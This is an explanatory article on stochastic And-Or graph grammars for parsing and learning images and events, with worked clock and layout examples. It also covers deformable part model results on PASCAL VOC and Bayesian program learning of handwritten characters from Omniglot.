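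A terminal node holds a template for a patch of the image. The template has attributes such as position, size, orientation and contrast. It also has "bonds" where it can connect to its neighbours. The smallest templates are edges, bars, corners and junctions. Seven of them make a capital T: three bars, the junction where they meet, and an end-piece for each of the three free ends.

A template can also represent a whole object. A distant face may cover so few pixels that its parts are invisible, so the grammar allows the face node to end in a single template. In a closer view, the same node splits into eyes, nose and mouth. Grammars for language do not need this option because people do not read sentences at different resolutions.

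The relations in R appear in the graph as horizontal links. At the lowest level, they join the bonds of neighbouring templates. Links between the parts of an object represent arrangements such as a hinge, parallel lines or concentric circles. Links between whole objects can represent one object supporting or hiding another, or a person riding a bicycle. Nodes may also share parts. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so the graph can store the wheel once and connect it to both.

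### A grammar for clocks

Zhu and Mumford use clocks as an example. A clock has hands, numerals and a frame, each of which comes in several forms. Their And-Or graph has a separate node for every numeral and allows up to three rings in the frame. The version below is smaller, and its probabilities are invented.

| Or-node | Alternatives | Illustrative probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | two hands, three hands | 0.7, 0.3 |
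| Numerals | Arabic, Roman, none | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Frame | one ring, two rings | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Shape of each ring | round, square | 0.9, 0.1 |

Suppose a clock has two hands, Roman numerals and two round rings. Its parse graph is:

```
clock
├── hands (two)
│   ├── hour hand
│   └── minute hand
├── numerals (Roman)
│   └── I, II, III ... XII
└── frame (two rings)
    ├── outer ring (round)
    └── inner ring (round)

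Sideways links
    hour hand -- minute hand    hinge
    numeral -- numeral          radial
    outer ring -- inner ring    concentric
```

The hinge link requires the hands to share a pivot, the radial links arrange the numerals around the dial, and the concentric link gives the rings a common centre.

We can count the clocks that this grammar can generate by working upwards from the terminal nodes, adding at each Or-node and multiplying at each And-node. A ring has 2 possible shapes, so a frame has 2 forms with one ring and 2 × 2 = 4 with two rings, or 6 in total. With 2 choices of hands and 3 of numerals, the grammar can generate 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 clocks.

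Adding one template, an octagonal ring, would raise the number of frames to 3 + 9 = 12 and double the number of clocks to 72. The number of designs grows much faster in larger graphs. Zhu and Mumford give an example with 81 terminal nodes and 531,441 possible structures, though some of these may be duplicates.

### The probability of one clock

The switches fix which parts a clock has, but they do not stop the minute hand from floating outside the frame. The probability model handles this by giving each parse graph pg an energy E, with lower energy for more plausible graphs:

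p(pg) = exp(−E(pg)) / Z

E(pg) = Σ λᵥ(ω(v)) + Σ λₜ(α(t)) + Σ λᵢⱼ(i, j)

The first sum covers the Or-nodes in the parse graph. Each term is the negative natural logarithm of the chosen branch's probability. The second sum covers the parts and penalises unusual attributes α, such as an hour hand that is as thick as it is long. The third sum covers the sideways links and penalises parts that fit together badly. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible parse graphs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

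For the clock drawn above, the branch probabilities multiply to 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0340, giving an energy of 3.38. Suppose the parts all look normal, so the second sum is zero, and the hinge, concentric and radial links contribute invented values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. These relation terms add 0.4 to the energy, which multiplies the score by exp(−0.4) = 0.67 and brings it to 0.0228.

Now suppose the minute hand's pivot is near the rim, which raises the hinge term from 0.1 to 5. The relation terms then add to 5.3, and the score falls to 0.00017. The well-made clock is about 134 times more probable than the broken one.

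Turning the scores into probabilities requires Z. To keep the sum short, we assume that each of the 36 designs has only these two layouts, with the same relation terms. Since the branch probabilities of all the designs add up to one, Z is exp(−0.4) + exp(−5.3) = 0.675. The well-made clock then has a probability of 0.0338 and the broken one 0.00025.

In a realistic model, parts can move continuously and Z is very hard to calculate. But Han and Zhu point out that Z is the same for every parse graph in the grammar, so it cancels when a program compares two interpretations. Realistic designs also differ in how many links they have, so the relation terms affect how often each branch occurs, and the branch numbers are no longer exact frequencies.

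The formula combines two older models. With only the first sum, it is a stochastic context-free grammar, "context-free" meaning that each node expands independently of the rest of the graph. The other two sums form a Markov random field, a model in which linked elements directly influence each other's probability. The designer of an ordinary Markov random field for images fixes the elements and links in advance, but in an And-Or graph they depend on the switches, so a clock with three hands has more hinge links than a clock with two. Language researchers had already combined models in a similar way by adding the frequencies of neighbouring word pairs to a grammar.

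Zhu and Mumford sample random clocks from a learned model to show what the relations contribute. When the model has only branch probabilities, the clocks have the right parts in the wrong places. They look more like real clocks as the model gains terms for relative position, relative size, the hinge and finally the containment of one part in another. This is a judgement by eye, based on five clocks at each stage.

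### Finding the parse graph of an image

To interpret an image I, a program runs the grammar in reverse, searching for the parse graph pg with the highest posterior probability. The prior, p(pg), comes from the energy formula, and the likelihood, p(I | pg), measures how well the templates in the parse graph account for the pixels.

There are three ways to find a node, which *X-ToM* (2019) illustrates with a system that locates people's body parts:

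- Direct detection (α) matches the node to image features without using its surroundings.
- Assembly (β) infers the node from parts that the system has already detected, as when two arms and a torso suggest an upper body. It can work even if something hides part of the person.
- Prediction (γ) infers the node from its parent, as when the outline of the lower body suggests where to look for the right leg. It helps when objects appear at very different sizes.

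A program can infer a whole object from one of its parts, then use the whole to predict the other parts. In *Scene Grammars, Factor Graphs, and Belief Propagation* (2016), a program is given only the fact that there is an eye at the centre of a scene. Eyes seldom occur alone in its grammar, so it infers that there is probably a face, and from the face it infers likely positions for a nose and a mouth.

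Zhu and Mumford's parsing algorithm keeps an "open" list of candidates and a "closed" list of accepted instances for each node. A candidate's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the competing hypothesis, both given the relevant image patch. In the simplest version, the algorithm accepts the candidate with the largest weight, adjusts the weights of overlapping candidates, and repeats until every remaining weight is below a threshold.

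The best order for these steps depends on the object. For a face, it may be quicker to detect the whole and then look for the parts, whereas for a cheetah against a similar background, starting from small patches is better. Zhu and Mumford suggest choosing the step that yields the most information per unit of computing time, but they leave the scheduling problem open.

Han and Zhu's program for indoor and street scenes is a simple case because its grammar has only one kind of terminal node, a flat rectangle seen in perspective. Its rules combine rectangles into rows, grids, boxes and nested pairs. In a picture of a kitchen, the program first finds straight edges and sorts them by the vanishing point they run towards. Two pairs of lines from different groups make a candidate rectangle. The program accepts 21 of these, one at a time, and then tries to group them. The table top, for example,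 could be one face of a box, so the program uses the box rule to predict two more faces and checks the image for them.

Grouping also shortens the description of the image. A rectangle in perspective takes eight numbers to specify, so three separate rectangles take 24. If the three form a row, eight numbers describe the outline of the row and four describe the divisions, for a total of 12.

In a test on 25 images, the program found more of the rectangles for a given number of false alarms when it used prediction than when it only worked upwards from the edges. In one picture of a building, the windows on the left were too faint to detect individually, but the program recovered them as members of a row. However, the row and grid rules sometimes produced rectangles that were not there, and the program could not withdraw a rectangle once it had accepted it, so an early mistake could spoil the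 rest of the parse. A typical parse graph had only about 20 nodes and took about three minutes to compute. Han and Zhu set some of the probabilities and the stopping thresholds by hand.

### Why images are harder to parse than sentences

A grammar can split a sentence in two only between neighbouring words, so a sentence of 64 words has 63 possible cuts. A standard parsing algorithm can therefore try every cut in every stretch of the sentence and store the best result for each. Its running time grows with the cube of the sentence's length.

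An eight-by-eight image also has 64 elements, but its regions can have any shape. If a rule splits the image into figure and background, each element can belong to either, which gives 2⁶⁴ possible splits, or about 18 billion billion. Storing the best parse of every region is therefore infeasible even for an image this small.

Images also lack the left-to-right order of words. A rule that builds a region by adding one patch at a time has only one derivation for a row of patches added in a fixed order, but an enormous number for the patches of a cheetah's coat, which can join in almost any order. Zhu and Mumford avoid such rules and group all the patches in a single step.

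*Stochastic And-Or Grammars* (Tu, 2015) proves that finding the most probable parse is NP-hard in general, even for context-free And-Or graphs, where relations may only connect parts of the same And-node. The problem becomes manageable if the number of valid groupings of each size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of elements. Sentences meet this condition, and so do images if every region must be a rectangle. The eight-by-eight image, for example, contains only 1,296 rectangles. However, rectangular regions suit scenes such as kitchens better than they suit animals such as cheetahs, which have irregular outlines.

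In *Submodular Field Grammars*, Friesen and Domingos allow regions of any shape by requiring the grammar to favour placing neighbouring pixels in the same part. With this requirement, a fast algorithm can find the best way to divide a region between two given interpretations without listing every possibility. The complete parse is still approximate, because the program improves it step by step and may stop before reaching the best one.

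Friesen and Domingos tested the method on 143 outdoor scenes, using features from a deep network at the terminal nodes. The network alone labelled 87.77 per cent of pixels correctly, and adding the grammar raised this to 90.03 per cent. A Markov random field without a grammar reached 87.93 per cent. But they generated a grammar for each test image, partly from the boundaries of the image's correct labels, rather than having the program learn it. The improvement is therefore evidence that a good grammar would help, but little evidence about whether a program could learn one.

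### What a parse graph can answer

A classifier might output only the word "bicycle", while a parse graph also identifies the wheels and frame, locates them in the image, records the alternative chosen at each Or-node, and shows how the parts fit together. If the answer is wrong, a person can often find the node where the error began. In one of Zhu and Mumford's examples, a program gives a man a nose like Pinocchio's because part of the background is almost the same shade as his face, and the error is easy to see in the division into regions.

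Some nodes in a parse graph may represent parts that are not visible in the image. Given a partly hidden bicycle, Zhu and Mumford's program detects the two wheels, uses them to predict the frame, and compares the prediction with the edges in the image. It cannot detect the saddle or the handlebars, so it samples plausible versions from the And-Or graph. A reader of the parse graph needs to know which parts the program matched to pixels and which it filled in.

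A program can also match a part to the wrong template. One grammar for clothed people contained hand poses from only 50 pictures. When a new picture showed a different pose, the program used the closest one it had. Zhu and Mumford report that viewers hardly notice the substitution. This is harmless in a cartoon but could mislead someone who wants to know what the person's hands were doing.

The parse graph is least informative about its terminal nodes. If a program detects a face directly, the parse graph records the face, its position and perhaps a score, but not which light and dark patches produced that score. The detector may combine many small numerical tests, none of which corresponds to anything with a name. Terminal nodes are even harder to interpret in later systems. In *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning* (2016), they are units of a deep network,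 so a person can follow the explanation from the object to its parts but finds only weights below them.

### Events and causes

And-Or graphs can also describe events. *Joint Video and Text Parsing for Understanding Events and Answering Queries* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2013) connects three kinds of graph to interpret surveillance videos.

- A spatial And-Or graph divides scenes and objects into parts. A table, for instance, is a top above four legs.
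- A temporal And-Or graph divides events into shorter events. Buying food may consist of waiting and then ordering, or of ordering without a wait.
- A causal And-Or graph gives the possible causes of a change. A door may open because someone unlocks and pushes it, or because it is automatic and someone walks up to it.

The energy of a combined parse graph is the sum of the energies of the three graphs, plus terms for the links between them. One link connects the action of ordering to the person who orders.

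The system also merges short written descriptions of each video with what it detects. A user can then ask questions in ordinary English. For one clip, the correct answers are that a man is buying food, that he is at a food truck, that he picks up the food between 0:46 and 0:51, and that he is buying it because he is hungry.

When several interpretations are possible, the system adds up the probabilities of all the parse graphs that support each answer. Suppose the most probable parse graph, with a probability of 0.4, shows the man waiting, while two others, with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, show him ordering. The system then prefers "ordering", which has a total probability of 0.6.

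Tu and colleagues tested the system on 15 clips from a hallway and 15 from a courtyard. It answered questions more accurately with video and text together than with either alone, and the gain from combining them was largest for "why" questions. Hunger, for example, is not visible on video, and the written descriptions did not always mention it. The system could supply this missing cause from its causal graph, which links hunger to buying food. But as the researchers let the system infer more, it eventually added only false statements.

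The answer "because he is hungry" is therefore a general assumption about people who buy food, applied to one man. The researchers wrote that assumption into the graph. They built all the graphs by hand, separately for the hallway and the courtyard, after seeing which objects and events the videos contained.

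## Learning And-Or graphs from images

Writing a new And-Or graph by hand for every scene takes too much work for general use. Three methods published in 2013, all co-authored by Song-Chun Zhu, learn the graphs from examples instead. They differ in how much a person has to supply and how much of a grammar they learn.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| And-Or templates | Pictures of one kind of object, with no parts marked | A hierarchy of parts that can move and have alternatives |
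| Grammar growing | Examples already divided into symbols | A complete grammar |
| And-Or trees | Photographs with a box around each object, and others without the object | A detector with a few sub-categories, each with a fixed set of rectangular parts |

### And-Or templates

Zhangzhang Si and Song-Chun Zhu's method can learn an And-Or graph from pictures of, for example, cat faces, without anyone marking the ears or eyes. The graph's terminal nodes are hybrid image templates. In *Learning Hybrid Image Templates (HIT) by Information Projection*, Si and Zhu learn each template from about 3 to 20 pictures. A template typically has 50 to 500 small patches, each representing an edge or bar, a texture, a flat area or a colour.

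*Learning AND-OR Templates for Professional Photograph Parsing and Guidance* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reuses the learning algorithm and describes it as a search through a large table. Each row is a training picture and each column is a candidate feature. Each entry measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the feature appears in the picture. Features that are strong in the same pictures form a block of high numbers, which becomes a part. For instance, the edges of a pointed ear should all be strong in every picture of a cat with pointed ears.

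The score of a block is a sum over its pictures i and features j:

score = Σ (βⱼ Rᵢⱼ − ln zⱼ)

Rᵢⱼ is the table entry, βⱼ is the weight of the feature, and zⱼ is a constant that depends on how common the feature is in ordinary images. If an edge is either present or absent, and appears in 90 per cent of the pictures in the block but only 10 per cent of ordinary images, the best-fitting values are β = 4.39 and z = 9. A picture's score then rises by 2.2 if it has the edge and falls by 2.2 if it lacks it. An edge that is as common in the block as in ordinary images does not change the score.

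After finding the parts, the program builds a new table with a column for each part and searches it for combinations that make up whole objects. *Unsupervised Learning of Stochastic AND-OR Templates for Object Modeling* calls the final step graph compression. This step simplifies the result and adds more Or-nodes. Some Or-nodes choose between different parts, while others let a part shift or deform.

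### Growing a grammar from memorised examples

Tu and colleagues argue that many earlier methods of unsupervised structure learning search for combinations and alternatives separately, which leads to errors when examples are few or ambiguous. Their method searches for both at once.

It begins with a grammar that simply memorises the training examples, with one branch of the top Or-node for each. This grammar fits the data as well as any grammar can, but its prior is tiny, because the prior is proportional to exp(−α × size) and the grammar is very long. The program then looks for repeated material that it can replace with a fragment such as:

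```
A  → O1 O2
O1 → pointed ears | round ears
O2 → short nose | long nose
```

Twelve invented drawings of animal faces illustrate one step. Each consists of ears, a nose and the same outline. Four have pointed ears and a short nose, four have pointed ears and a long nose, and four have round ears and a short nose. The memorising grammar therefore gives each of these three combinations a probability of 1/3.

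Replacing "ears, nose" with the single symbol A saves one symbol in each drawing, or 12 in total. The fragment's rules add six symbols on their right-hand sides, so the grammar shrinks by six overall. If each symbol counts as one unit of size and α is 0.5, the prior rises by a factor of e³, or about 20.

However, the new grammar fits the drawings less well. Two thirds of them have pointed ears and two thirds have a short nose, so it gives pointed ears with a short nose a probability of 4/9 and the other two observed combinations 2/9 each. The remaining 1/9 goes to round ears with a long nose, which no drawing contains. The likelihood falls to 12 per cent of its former value, but the posterior still rises by a factor of about 2.5 (20 × 0.12), so the program can accept the fragment. With only nine drawings, three of each kind, the posterior would fall by 7 per cent and the program would keep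 memorising.

At each step the program compares many candidate fragments, and it stops when none raises the posterior. Adding a single Or-node usually lowers the posterior even when the true grammar contains that node, so the fragments combine And-nodes and Or-nodes.

Tu and colleagues first tested the method on 61 videos of indoor activities, using 55 for training and six for testing. People had marked when each basic action, such as sitting, began and ended. The score was an F-measure, which is 1 when the events the grammar finds cover exactly the same stretches of video as the events people marked. The best of three variants scored 0.83, and two older methods scored 0.81 and 0.76. The researchers then made the task harder by dividing sitting and standing into three arbitrary subtypes each. The older methods fell to 0.20 and 0.58, while the best variant, a different one this time, scored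 0.81. That variant had scored 0.77 on the original videos. Small differences mean little with six test videos, but the gap on the harder task is large.

The image test used 320 pictures of bear, cat, cow and wolf faces. Tu and colleagues' grammar had a perplexity of 67.5, against 129.4 for Si and Zhu's method. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean probability that a model assigns to new examples, so the new grammar gave a typical unseen face nearly twice the probability. This is good evidence that it combined the symbols better, but not that it could find them, because Tu and colleagues used Si and Zhu's procedure to turn the pixels into symbols.

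### Deformable part models

The third method works on ordinary photographs and was tested on the PASCAL VOC challenge, a much harder public test. A program has to draw a box around every object of 20 kinds, including cars, sofas and people, and give each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than half. Accepting less confident boxes finds more objects but usually adds more errors. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, with 100 as a perfect score.

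The method to beat was the deformable part model. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, represent an object with a coarse template for the whole and several finer templates for its parts. The templates match edge directions, which the program tallies in cells of eight by eight pixels. These tallies are called HOG features. Each part has a usual position but can move away from it at a cost:

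score = match of the whole + Σ (match of the part − cost of moving it) + constant

Training starts with a penalty of 0.1 × (dx² + dy²) for moving a part, where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances in cells. Moving a part two cells to the right and one down incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the move is worthwhile only if it improves the part's match score by more than 0.5.

The training photographs have boxes around the objects but no marks for the parts, so the program alternates between two steps. It uses its current templates to find the best position for every part, then uses those positions to adjust the templates to separate objects from background.

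A detector of this kind is already a small And-Or graph. An Or-node chooses between views of an object, such as the side and front of a bicycle, and an And-node joins the parts of each view. Felzenszwalb and colleagues describe visual grammars as their ultimate goal, but they approached it gradually because richer models are harder to train and had often performed worse than simple ones.

The program uses two rules of thumb. It sorts the training objects into views by the proportions of their bounding boxes, and it places six parts, one at a time, where the coarse template has its strongest remaining weights.

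### Searching all the layouts

*Discriminatively Trained And-Or Tree Models for Object Detection*, by Song, Wu and colleagues, replaces both rules of thumb with a search. They place a grid over the object and treat every rectangle of cells above a minimum size as a possible part. Each rectangle gets an Or-node, whose options are to keep the rectangle whole, as a terminal node, or to cut it in two horizontally or vertically. Each possible cut is an And-node, and its children are the Or-nodes of the two smaller rectangles.

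As with the clocks, the numbers of layouts multiply at And-nodes and add up at Or-nodes, minus any layout that appears twice. A strip of two cells has two layouts, whole or cut. A two-by-two grid can stay whole, which is one layout. A vertical cut leaves two strips with two layouts each, which gives four, and a horizontal cut gives another four. Both cuts can lead to four single cells, so one layout has been counted twice:

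1 + 4 + 4 − 1 = 8

Song and colleagues swap the two rules in their prose, apparently by mistake. Their published total for a three-by-three grid is 319, while the rules above give 320. They probably left out the undivided grid, which is also missing from their count of terminal nodes.

A grid of 10 by 12 cells has 3.9 billion possible layouts if each part is at least two by two cells, not counting layouts with overlapping parts, which the method also allows. The graph represents these 3.9 billion layouts with only 1,409 terminal nodes and 5,209 And-nodes because layouts share pieces.

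Three rules give every node a score for an image:

- A terminal node takes its best value of appearance match minus deformation cost, over all the positions it could move to.
- An Or-node takes the maximum of its children's scores.
- An And-node takes the sum of its children's scores.

Suppose that on a two-by-two grid the terminal nodes have these invented scores:

| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole grid | 5 |
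| Top row | 3 |
| Bottom row | 2 |
| Left column | 1 |
| Right column | 3.5 |
| Top left, top right and bottom left cells | 1 each |
| Bottom right cell | 2 |

The best score for the top row is 3, from leaving it whole (cutting it scores 1 + 1 = 2), and the best for the bottom row is also 3, from cutting it (1 + 2, against 2 for leaving it whole). Cutting the grid horizontally therefore scores 3 + 3 = 6. Similarly, the left column scores 2 and the right column 3.5, so cutting the grid vertically scores 5.5. The uncut grid scores 5, so the horizontal cut is best, and the layout is one wide part above two small ones. The program solves each piece once and reuses the answer, a technique called dynamic programming that the standard algorithm for parsing sentences also uses.

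Song and colleagues choose the finished detector's layout with the same kind of search, using error rates instead of scores. The program measures how well each possible part separates pictures of the object from other pictures. Each Or-node keeps the child with the lowest error, and the program then follows these choices down from the top of the graph to get the final layout.

They call this layout globally optimal, but a search that keeps only the best option for each rectangle can miss a better combination when layouts are judged by error rate. Scores add up, so the best choice for one piece remains the best whatever is chosen for the other. Error rates don't combine this way, because two parts with mediocre error rates may do very well together if they fail on different pictures.

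The method also learns the sub-categories. It compares two training objects at every terminal node, then adds the similarities at And-nodes and averages them at Or-nodes, so the overall similarity takes every layout into account. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to group the objects and helps to choose the number of groups, which was three for the horses.

After training, the detector discards most of the graph and keeps one Or-node for the sub-categories and one layout for each sub-category. The result is a deformable part model with better-chosen parts, which were found using the full graph of 3.9 billion layouts.

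### Better parts or better groups?

On PASCAL VOC 2007, Song and colleagues reached a mean average precision of 34.7, against 32.5 for the latest release of the deformable part model. Their detector scored best of the five they compared in 17 of the 20 classes. On VOC 2010 the lead was smaller, 29.4 against 28.6, and their detector scored better in 13 classes. The sofa class, where the score rose from 18.2 to 25.3, accounts for about two fifths of that lead. All the detectors in these comparisons used HOG features, so the choice of features does not explain the gain. Neural detectors later beat all of these scores.

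Song and colleagues changed the sub-categories and the part layouts together and did not test them separately. An earlier experiment suggests that the sub-categories may explain much of the gain. Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012), in *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, kept the usual way of placing parts but grouped the training objects by appearance, with 15 groups per class. They also tried both groupings with rigid templates in place of movable parts. These are their scores on VOC 2007:

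| Sub-categories | With movable parts | Without movable parts |
|---|---|---|
| By proportions of the box | 32.3 | 27.3 |
| By appearance | 34.6 | 30.9 |

Better groups alone raised the score by 2.3 points, about as much as Song and colleagues gained by changing both the groups and the layouts. The layouts may still have helped, because the two studies used different clustering methods. Movable parts also added 3.7 points with the better groups. But the headline score is weaker evidence for choosing among billions of layouts than it first appears.

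*Mid-level Representation for Visual Recognition* (2015) describes a disagreement among researchers over whether detectors owed their performance to sub-categories or to parts. One argument for parts is that they let a detector recognise arrangements absent from its training data, which helps most when training examples are few.

### Would a person name these parts?

Song and colleagues' program selects the rectangles that give fewer errors. It will select half a wheel and a strip of bumper over a whole wheel if they separate cars from other things better. The researchers did not ask people to name the parts the program found.

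Felzenszwalb and colleagues label two parts of their person model "head" and "right shoulder", but their program placed those parts without using names. They also note that training on parts people have marked can produce a worse detector if those parts are poorly suited to detection, which is a reason not to insist on named parts. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), however, warns that an earlier method, which built And-Or graphs by clustering, may produce parts that nobody can explain.

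People are an interesting case because their body parts have agreed names. Song and colleagues' detector did worse on people than the ordinary deformable part model in both years, scoring 41.4 against 43.5 and then 37.9 against 41.0. A detector called poselets, trained on pictures with hand-marked key points, scored 48.5 on the 2010 photographs. It also used different training data, so the key points may not explain its higher score.

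Even unnamed parts can help a researcher find a fault in a model. The deformable part model did badly on cats, and its 20 most confident false detections were cat faces, with boxes that left out the rest of the animal. Many training pictures showed only a cat's face, and the researchers could see by looking at the template that one of the model's two views had become a face template.

Tu and colleagues' event grammars are easier to read. One describes picking up rubbish and throwing it away in terms of standing, squatting and bending down. People had named those actions before learning began, just as doctors had named the diagnoses in the stroke data.

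### And-Or graphs since 2024

*Towards Visual Syntactical Understanding* (2024) dismisses most earlier image grammars as work from before deep learning that used simple primitives and data. Researchers still use And-Or graphs, but for narrower tasks than general object detection. For example, *Leveraging Surgical Activity Grammar for Primary Intention Prediction in Laparoscopy Procedures* (2024) uses one to divide keyhole operations into phases and specific actions.

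Jin and colleagues apply Si and Zhu's approach to the composition of photographs. A neural network, YOLOv8, first finds and outlines the objects in 10 to 15 admired pictures on one theme. Their program then learns a template for each kind of object, followed by a scene template that describes how the objects are arranged. It can compare a new photograph with the scene template and flag problems such as a missing or badly placed element.

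They also tested whether templates could separate good photographs from poor ones, as rated by people. The new templates were right 85.65 per cent of the time, compared with 83.09 per cent for the older And-Or templates and 85.71 per cent for ResNet50, a standard deep network from 2015. The templates' scores followed the human ratings more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 against 0.78.

Jin and colleagues list 2,300 parameters for their templates and 250 million for ResNet50. The ResNet50 figure is about ten times the network's usual size, and the template figure cannot include YOLOv8, which has millions of parameters. The results caption also names a dataset of clothing pictures instead of the photographs described in the text, so the near-tie needs confirmation.

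Some of the same researchers, with Song-Chun Zhu, later extended the templates to art and design in *Learning AND–OR Templates for Compositional Representation in Art and Design* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Their graph grows new branches from unlabelled pictures that match the existing template well enough. They report results competitive with deep networks and closer agreement with human ratings.

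*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans, 2026) reports a similar result without an And-Or graph. Its interpretable method groups the elements of a picture in a way modelled on human perception, and was competitive with large pretrained models when the image encoders in both were kept fixed.

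## How Bayesian program learning works

A BPL program describes how a person could have drawn a picture, whereas an And-Or graph describes how the parts of the finished picture fit together. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) developed the method to model how people who have seen an unfamiliar letter once can recognise it in someone else's handwriting and write it themselves.

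The characters come from Omniglot, a dataset the researchers collected for this kind of work. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and an invented script from the television series *Futurama*. Twenty people copied each character on a web page, using a mouse or trackpad. The page recorded every drawing movement as well as the finished image.

### Types, tokens and images

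BPL distinguishes between a character type, such as the capital T, and a token, which is one person's T on one occasion. The model works in three stages. It invents a type, draws tokens of that type, and turns each token into an image. For M drawings of one character, the joint probability is

p(ψ, θ₁…θ_M, I₁…I_M) = p(ψ) × ∏ₘ p(θₘ | ψ) × p(Iₘ | θₘ)

Here ψ is the type, θₘ is the mth drawing and Iₘ is its image. The factor p(ψ) measures how plausible the character is before anyone has drawn it. The factor p(θₘ | ψ) is the probability that someone writing this character would make this drawing, and p(Iₘ | θₘ) is the probability that the drawing would produce exactly the black and white pixels in Iₘ.

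### Inventing a character

A stroke begins when the pen touches the page and ends when it lifts. Within a stroke, brief pauses separate shorter movements, or sub-strokes. The probability of a type is a product over its strokes:

p(ψ) = p(κ) × ∏ᵢ p(nᵢ | κ) × p(Sᵢ | nᵢ) × p(Rᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁)

The model samples the number of strokes κ. For each stroke, it then samples the number of sub-strokes nᵢ, the shape Sᵢ, and the relation Rᵢ to earlier strokes. The number of sub-strokes depends on κ because characters with many strokes tend to have simpler ones.

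That dependence was new in 2015. Two years earlier, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had described a forerunner with the same three stages and much the same search method in *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*. The earlier model kept adding sub-strokes until it randomly drew a special "stop" symbol, regardless of how many strokes the character had.

The shape of a stroke has its own factors:

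p(Sᵢ | nᵢ) = p(zᵢ₁) × ∏ⱼ₌₂ p(zᵢⱼ | zᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) × ∏ⱼ p(xᵢⱼ | zᵢⱼ) × p(yᵢⱼ | zᵢⱼ)

Each zᵢⱼ indexes an entry in a library of 1,250 basic movements, or primitives (the forerunner had 1,000). The choice depends on the previous primitive, which lets the model capture right angles and repeated movements. The model then samples xᵢⱼ, five control points that shape a smooth curve, and yᵢⱼ, the size of the curve. Both vary around values typical of the primitive, so each primitive can produce a family of similar curves.

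Finally, the relation determines where the stroke starts. There are four kinds:

| Relation | Where the stroke starts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | At a position that does not depend on earlier strokes | 34% |
| Start | At the beginning of an earlier stroke | 5% |
| End | At the end of an earlier stroke | 11% |
| Along | At some point along an earlier stroke | 50% |

For any relation except "independent", the model also samples one of the earlier strokes uniformly at random. For an "along" relation, it then samples a point on that stroke, also uniformly.

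In words, a program for the capital T might be:

```
strokes: 2

stroke 1
    shape: one sub-stroke, a line to the right
    start: independent, upper left

stroke 2
    shape: one sub-stroke, a line downwards
    start: along stroke 1, halfway
```

### Drawing it

Nobody writes the same T twice, so running the program adds noise:

p(θ | ψ) = p(A) × p(σ) × p(ε) × ∏ᵢ p(R′ᵢ | Rᵢ) × p(Lᵢ | R′ᵢ, earlier strokes) × ∏ⱼ p(x′ᵢⱼ | xᵢⱼ) × p(y′ᵢⱼ | yᵢⱼ)

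The primes mark the values for this drawing. The control points x′ and sizes y′ vary around those of the type. The relation R′ stays the same, except that an "along" attachment can slide a little, so the stem of the T may hang slightly off centre. The starting point Lᵢ is close to where the relation puts it. The transformation A then stretches or shifts the whole drawing, and σ and ε set the amounts of blur and pixel noise.

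To make the image, the program lays ink along the pen's path, thickens the line and blurs it. This gives each of the 105 × 105 pixels a probability ρ of being black. Pixel noise changes that probability to

p(black) = (1 − ε) × ρ + ε × (1 − ρ)

If ε is 0.01, a pixel that the pen never reaches still has a 1 per cent chance of being black. The probability of the image is the product of the probabilities of its 11,025 pixels. Blur and noise make the search easier, because a program whose strokes are nearly in the right place scores higher than one whose strokes are far off.

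### What the model learned from pen recordings

Lake and colleagues trained the model on 30 "background" alphabets, including Latin, Greek, Hebrew and Korean, and kept the other 20 for testing. Training used the recorded pen movements as well as the images. Much of the prior depends on these recordings, because an image doesn't show where the pen paused, the order of the strokes or their direction.

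To build the library of primitives, the researchers cut each recorded stroke wherever the pen moved less than a pixel in 50 milliseconds. Discarding very short pieces left about 55,000 sub-strokes, which a clustering algorithm grouped by shape and size into the 1,250 primitives. Since each primitive has a direction, the library also captures habits such as drawing from top to bottom and from left to right.

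Simple counts were also used to estimate how many strokes characters have, which primitives follow each other, and where strokes begin. Starting positions cluster in the upper left, especially for earlier strokes.

The shares of the four relations and the amount of variation between drawings cannot be computed directly from the recordings, so the researchers fitted programs to 800 background images, using temporary settings based on an earlier model. They calculated the shares in the table from the fitted programs, of which there were about 1,600. To estimate the variation, they refitted the programs to other drawings of the same characters and measured how much the shapes, sizes and attachments changed. Both estimates therefore depend partly on how well the search worked with the temporary settings.

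The researchers call this background training "learning to learn". It teaches the model what characters are generally like, so that it can learn a new one from a single example. When the researchers replaced the learned preferences with uniform distributions, the natural way of drawing a plus sign had exactly the same prior probability as various odd ways.

During testing, the model receives only images. But a neural network trained on the background images alone learned from less information than the model did, which matters when comparing the two.

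### What the researchers wrote by hand

The researchers designed the model's structure, and training set its parameters. They decided that characters consist of strokes and strokes of sub-strokes, that each sub-stroke has five control points, and that a stroke can start in four ways. They also specified how a pen leaves ink. Lake and colleagues describe the causal representations as "prewired".

"Program" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary software. Every character uses the same drawing procedure, and learning a new character means choosing its strokes, shapes and relations. The learner cannot add a loop, a condition or a fifth kind of relation.

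Some of BPL's built-in assumptions are clearly too simple. It lets a stroke's starting point depend on the other strokes but generates the stroke's shape independently. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, point out that the strokes of real characters are not independent, and that characters sampled from BPL's prior lack the complexity of real ones. The programs BPL fits to real images can look much more structured than these samples because the images supply structure that the prior lacks.

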